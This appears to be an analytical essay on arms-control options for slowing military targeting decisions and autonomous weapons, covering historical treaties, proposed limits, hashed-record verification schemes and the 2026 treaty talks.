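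The treaties mostly fell out of use rather than expiring. Britain's treaty was to last five years and then remain in force until 12 months after either side gave notice, and Chile's was still in force after more than 70 years. The United States had no such treaty with Germany, so Bryan's system did not delay American entry into the First World War. The United Nations Charter later banned most uses of force outright, which left little purpose for a temporary ban.

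Article 12 of the League Covenant required members to take serious disputes to arbitration, a court or the League Council, and barred them from going to war until three months after the decision or report. The Council had six months to report, so the wait could last about nine months. When Greek troops entered Bulgaria in October 1925, the Council's acting president reminded both governments of Article 12, and the Greeks withdrew within days. Italy invaded Ethiopia ten years later without waiting. The Council quickly found that Italy had broken Article 12, but League members left oil out of their sanctions and Italy completed its conquest.

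Article 12 also left a gap because it used the word "war", and Japan never declared one when it seized Manchuria in 1931. Bryan's treaty with France was harder to evade because it barred "any act of force". A modern rule would need similar care over words such as "strike", "target" and "identify". It would also be harder to check, since anyone could see Italian troops crossing a border but few outsiders know how long an officer spent considering a target.

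### What a rule could limit

In a 2024 undergraduate thesis, Ramirez proposes a treaty that would require "a minimum time between identifying and striking targets" in cities. Ramirez calls it a small step that would allow more oversight, but does not specify the length of the delay, any exemptions or a way to check compliance. The thesis gives a reason why the delay might be bearable. Advanced armies in cities often fight militias that cannot match their speed, so they can slow down without falling behind. That is a fair point about the campaign against Islamic State in Mosul, but it does not apply to Ukraine, which is fighting an army that can compete with it for speed.

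A minimum interval of three hours would have given staff time to estimate civilian harm properly before the al-Mansur strike of 2003. It would not have changed the Kabul strike of 2021, because drones had already followed the car for about eight hours. The school at Minab had been on file as a military site for years, so any interval that started when the target was identified would have ended long before the war. The interval should therefore start when a reviewer receives a complete file with recent images.

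A cap on approvals would have mattered more in Gaza. A limit of ten an hour would have given a reviewer six minutes for each name instead of the reported 20 seconds, enough time to look at the intelligence behind it. At that rate, approving all 37,000 names would have taken 100 reviewers 37 hours each. The cap should count only approvals, so that a reviewer can reject a weak nomination without using up the allowance.

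Programmers can also build pauses into targeting software. At Minab, for example, the program could have blocked a building from moving to the next stage until someone added an image less than 90 days old. Since senior commanders reportedly bypassed the existing warnings, for such a block to be useful, a second person from outside the team responsible for meeting the deadline would have to approve any waiver.

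A rule could limit how long autonomous weapons operate and over what area. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, recalls a United Nations report alleging that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. Turkey's defence-industry chief denied that anyone had used it that way. The Kargu-2 can fly for only about half an hour, so a one-hour limit would have made no difference. Confining it to a stretch of road that its operators were watching might have protected people elsewhere, though the drone would still have chosen which soldiers to attack.

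If the allegation is true, requiring human confirmation would have made someone look at those soldiers before the drone attacked. It would have changed nothing at Minab, where people had already approved the target.

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), by two physicists who campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons, sets a stricter test for confirmation. An operator might have to take one deliberate action to select a target and another to fire. The commander would need enough information to judge the attack without relying on a machine's assessment or even on "preprocessing of raw data". Without that information, the commander would have to hold fire. This test would force an army to allow time for real review, but taken literally it would also rule out an ordinary radar screen, which shows processed data.

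Each form of rule has its own loopholes and needs its own exemptions.

| Rule | Easy way around it | Exemption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum interval before a strike | List targets early, so that the time has already passed | Incoming missiles and targets about to attack people |
| Cap on approvals per reviewer | Count a whole street as one target, or let untrained staff approve | Emergencies in which troops or civilians are under fire |
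| Pauses built into software | Relabel a risky strike as routine, or switch off the warning | Immediate danger, with a record of who waived the pause |
| Limits on area and duration | Renew the authorization automatically, or launch one weapon after another | Fixed defences that have to stay on for days |
| Human confirmation | Approve by reflex | Missiles that arrive faster than a person can react |

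An exemption for missile defence could still leave room for human decisions. Gubrud and Altmann propose that a defensive system should wait for a human decision until it has to fire automatically for safety. If a missile will hit in 60 seconds and the gun must fire at least 20 seconds before impact, the crew has 40 seconds to decide. The system would fire by itself only if they had not decided by then. This suits defensive weapons better than a fixed delay because it gives the crew all the time available before the system must fire.

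### Why outsiders cannot easily see speed

A limit on decision speed would be harder to check than a limit on missile silos, which inspectors can count and satellites can photograph. The speed of a targeting decision depends on software, staffing and orders, so a commander can cut the review time from six minutes to 20 seconds overnight without changing anything a satellite could see.

Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that autonomous weapons pose a similar problem. The same drone can attack under remote control or by itself, depending on its software. Armed forces would regard inspecting that software as far too intrusive. Even if they allowed it, they could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left. An American commission on AI and national security concluded that arms control of AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", though it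 recommended research into ways to verify it.

States have often accepted rules that nobody verifies. Uppsala University examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers as rules that states regularly respect without any checks. But armies lose little by giving up dumdum bullets. If generals believe that speed wins battles, they have more reason to cheat on a rule that slows them down, and to suspect their rivals of cheating.

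Some signs that a weapon is operating without human control would be visible from outside. Kallenborn suggests that sensors could detect reactions too fast for a human. Altmann adds that a swarm might split into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could control. Investigators can also examine crashed drones. A drone with no means of receiving remote commands probably operated by itself, while one without a specialized AI chip probably did not. Encryption or a self-destruct device could hide this evidence.

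These clues could reveal that nobody was in control, but they are much less useful for detecting that a person decided in a hurry. Someone watching an air strike cannot tell whether the officer who approved it took 20 seconds or six minutes, because the watcher does not know when the officer received the file.

### Sealed records

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking attacks afterwards. For every attack by a remotely operated weapon, the armed force would save what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. A program would then compute a hash, a short code derived from the record. Changing even one bit would produce a different code, and nobody could reconstruct the record from the code.

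The state would keep the record. The time of the command and a hash, a code computed from the record, would go into a "glass box", a device whose workings are open to inspection. An international organization would collect the hashes regularly. The weapon would carry a similar box. Months later, the organization could ask for the original record and compute the hash again. If the two hashes matched, the record would not have been changed since the first hash was made. If the time of the command came before the time of firing, that would support the claim that a person had ordered the attack.

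The scheme was designed to prove human control. To check pace as well, it would need a second time stamp, made when the reviewer first opens the complete file, because the sealed record starts only shortly before the operator selects a target and may leave out most of the review. If a reviewer opened a file at 10:00:00 and approved the strike at 10:00:20, inspectors could see that the review lasted 20 seconds. Reviewers might then open ten files at once to make each review look longer, but the identity codes would show the overlap.

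Altmann says inspectors could choose which attacks to check at random or in response to suspicions. Random checks would detect frequent haste much more reliably than rare haste. Suppose a force carries out thousands of strikes and inspectors check 60 at random. If 5% of all the strikes were hurried, the inspectors would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one hurried strike. If only 1% were hurried, the chance would be about 45%.

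This works only if the force seals a record of every strike. A government could keep some weapons off the register, although an unexplained attack might expose the omission. The time stamps cannot show whether the reviewer was thinking, or whether a superior had already ordered the staff to approve everything. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study how states might cheat, and that weapons that destroy themselves in an attack need a different procedure. He expects little extra cost because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks. He thinks the main obstacle is a lack of political will.

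The organization might not see a record until months after an attack, perhaps when the war was already over. A state tempted to cheat would therefore weigh a possible advantage now against exposure later. Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that routine inspections and each state's own intelligence would make the risk of cheating outweigh its "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". That seems optimistic if a government thinks it is about to lose a war.

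### Inspections, audits and secrecy

Inspectors could check a pause built into software more directly than a cap on approvals. CSET's *AI Verification* describes inspections that look for AI chips and trace which parts of a weapon they control. Inspectors could also take a hash of the approved code and compare it with a hash of the installed code on later visits. If the approved code included a ten-minute lock, this comparison would cover it. A cap on approvals depends on how many people are on duty, so inspectors could only use logs to check whether a force respected it.

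Any check gives away some information, and armed forces will judge a proposal partly by what an enemy could learn.

| Check | What it shows about pace | What an enemy could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed codes with time stamps | When someone approved each strike | How many strikes a unit makes, and when |
| Original records, months later | How long the review took and what the reviewer saw | The quality of sensors and intelligence, though partly out of date |
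| Inspection of chips and code | Whether a built-in pause exists | Technical weaknesses, if an inspector leaks them |
| Observation and crashed drones | Whether a machine probably acted alone | Little that it could not already see |
| Audit by a national inspector | Everything in the logs | Nothing, unless the audit leaks |

Someone who broke into the database of codes could understand the time stamps but not the hashes, although Gubrud and Altmann say the intruder would find only "strings of gibberish". An enemy usually knows when it has been hit, so it would learn little from the times of strikes. It would learn more from average review times, because the crew of a mobile launcher could use them to work out how long it had to move. The crew could learn the same thing from a published fixed minimum interval, which is another reason to exempt such targets or set their intervals in secret.

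A national audit avoids most of these risks. An inspector general with a security clearance could read last month's logs and report to the legislature. The military would first have to keep such logs, since the US military says it cannot tell whether it used AI in a particular strike. A national audit can make a force obey its own rules, but a rival government has no reason to trust an audit it cannot see. Persuading the rival to slow down as well would require international checks.

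### Treaty talks and national rules in December 2026

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states, and any of them can block a decision. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that before the convention's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether the rules should be binding.

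About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Brazil, Austria and five other states formally proposed negotiating a treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, Russian objections to procedure had forced some formal sessions to be cancelled. Delegates argued over a few words through the night and reached a compromise early on 21 November.

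The compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding treaty was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It said 163 states had called for negotiations through a resolution approved in October by the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Such resolutions show how much support a treaty has but do not oblige states to negotiate.

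These talks concern human control and limits on weapons, and don't address how long a person must have to decide. They cover autonomous weapons, so a system like Maven falls outside them as long as a person approves each strike. The expert group's 2023 report came closest to addressing time when it called for limits on the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. Those limits would restrict how long a machine can act, but a person could still authorize its use in a few seconds.

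Some observers and former officers want states to prepare for negotiations outside the convention, where no single country could block a text. Campaigners took this route to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they fear Russia. The countries with the fastest forces could likewise stay out of a treaty on slower decisions, and some members could leave when they felt threatened.

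The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much time this judgment needs. Under the directive, a weapon should complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask for further instructions. Gubrud and Altmann criticized the original 2012 version because it left unclear what an operator had to do to "select" a target, which might mean only saying "Go" when shown a single possible target.

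Congress has mainly asked for information. It requires the department to report changes to the directive and, until the end of 2029, to submit regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It has also declared a policy that AI should not undermine the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Congress could ask for average review times in the same reports without first deciding how long a review should take.

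After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a channel would make a delay more useful, though it does not itself create one, because either government could use it to explain a mistaken attack before the other responded.

### National doctrine as a second-best

An armed force can slow its own decisions without a treaty. A military manual could limit the number of approvals outside emergencies, require the date of the latest image on every file and make commanders record their reasons for waiving a check. The force could start within weeks, compare the results with its earlier error rates and adjust the limit if it was wrong. General McChrystal's 2009 order in Afghanistan shows how quickly a commander can change practice.

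The next commander or minister can undo rules set in doctrine as quickly as they were made, as Defense Secretary Hegseth did when he cut the units that worked to reduce civilian harm. Doctrine also gives a rival no assurance that the force will slow down. It is therefore best suited to cases where a force benefits from slowing down regardless of what its opponent does, such as checking fixed targets against recent images.

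As a middle course, states could seal records without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the codes and later confirm that a recording was genuine. A state accused of bombing a hospital in haste could then release the record to show how long the review took. It might release only favorable records, but its silence about other strikes would also attract attention.

National rules can eventually become customary law. In 1863, during the American Civil War, President Lincoln issued the Lieber Code, a set of instructions for the Union army. Delegates drew on it when they drafted the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, and in 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal held that the Hague rules on land war had become customary law by 1939. This took about 80 years, and targeting software develops faster than that.

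Customary law can form faster, but it needs more than similar manuals. The International Court of Justice held in 1969 that a practice becomes custom only if states follow it widely and almost uniformly, including the states it affects most, and do so because they believe the law requires it. For a rule on slowing, the states affected most would include the United States, China, Russia and Israel. The United States has resisted treating manuals as proof of custom, and told the ICRC in 2006 that they often contain rules states follow as policy, without thinking the law requires them.

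A manual that describes a ten-minute review as "good practice" would therefore do little to create customary law. To create it, a state would have to say that it considers such a review legally necessary when time allows. It would also have to give other states evidence that it follows the rule, but review times are normally secret. The state could publish one figure a year, such as the share of strikes on fixed targets that got at least ten minutes of review, without revealing to an enemy how long the review of any particular strike would take.
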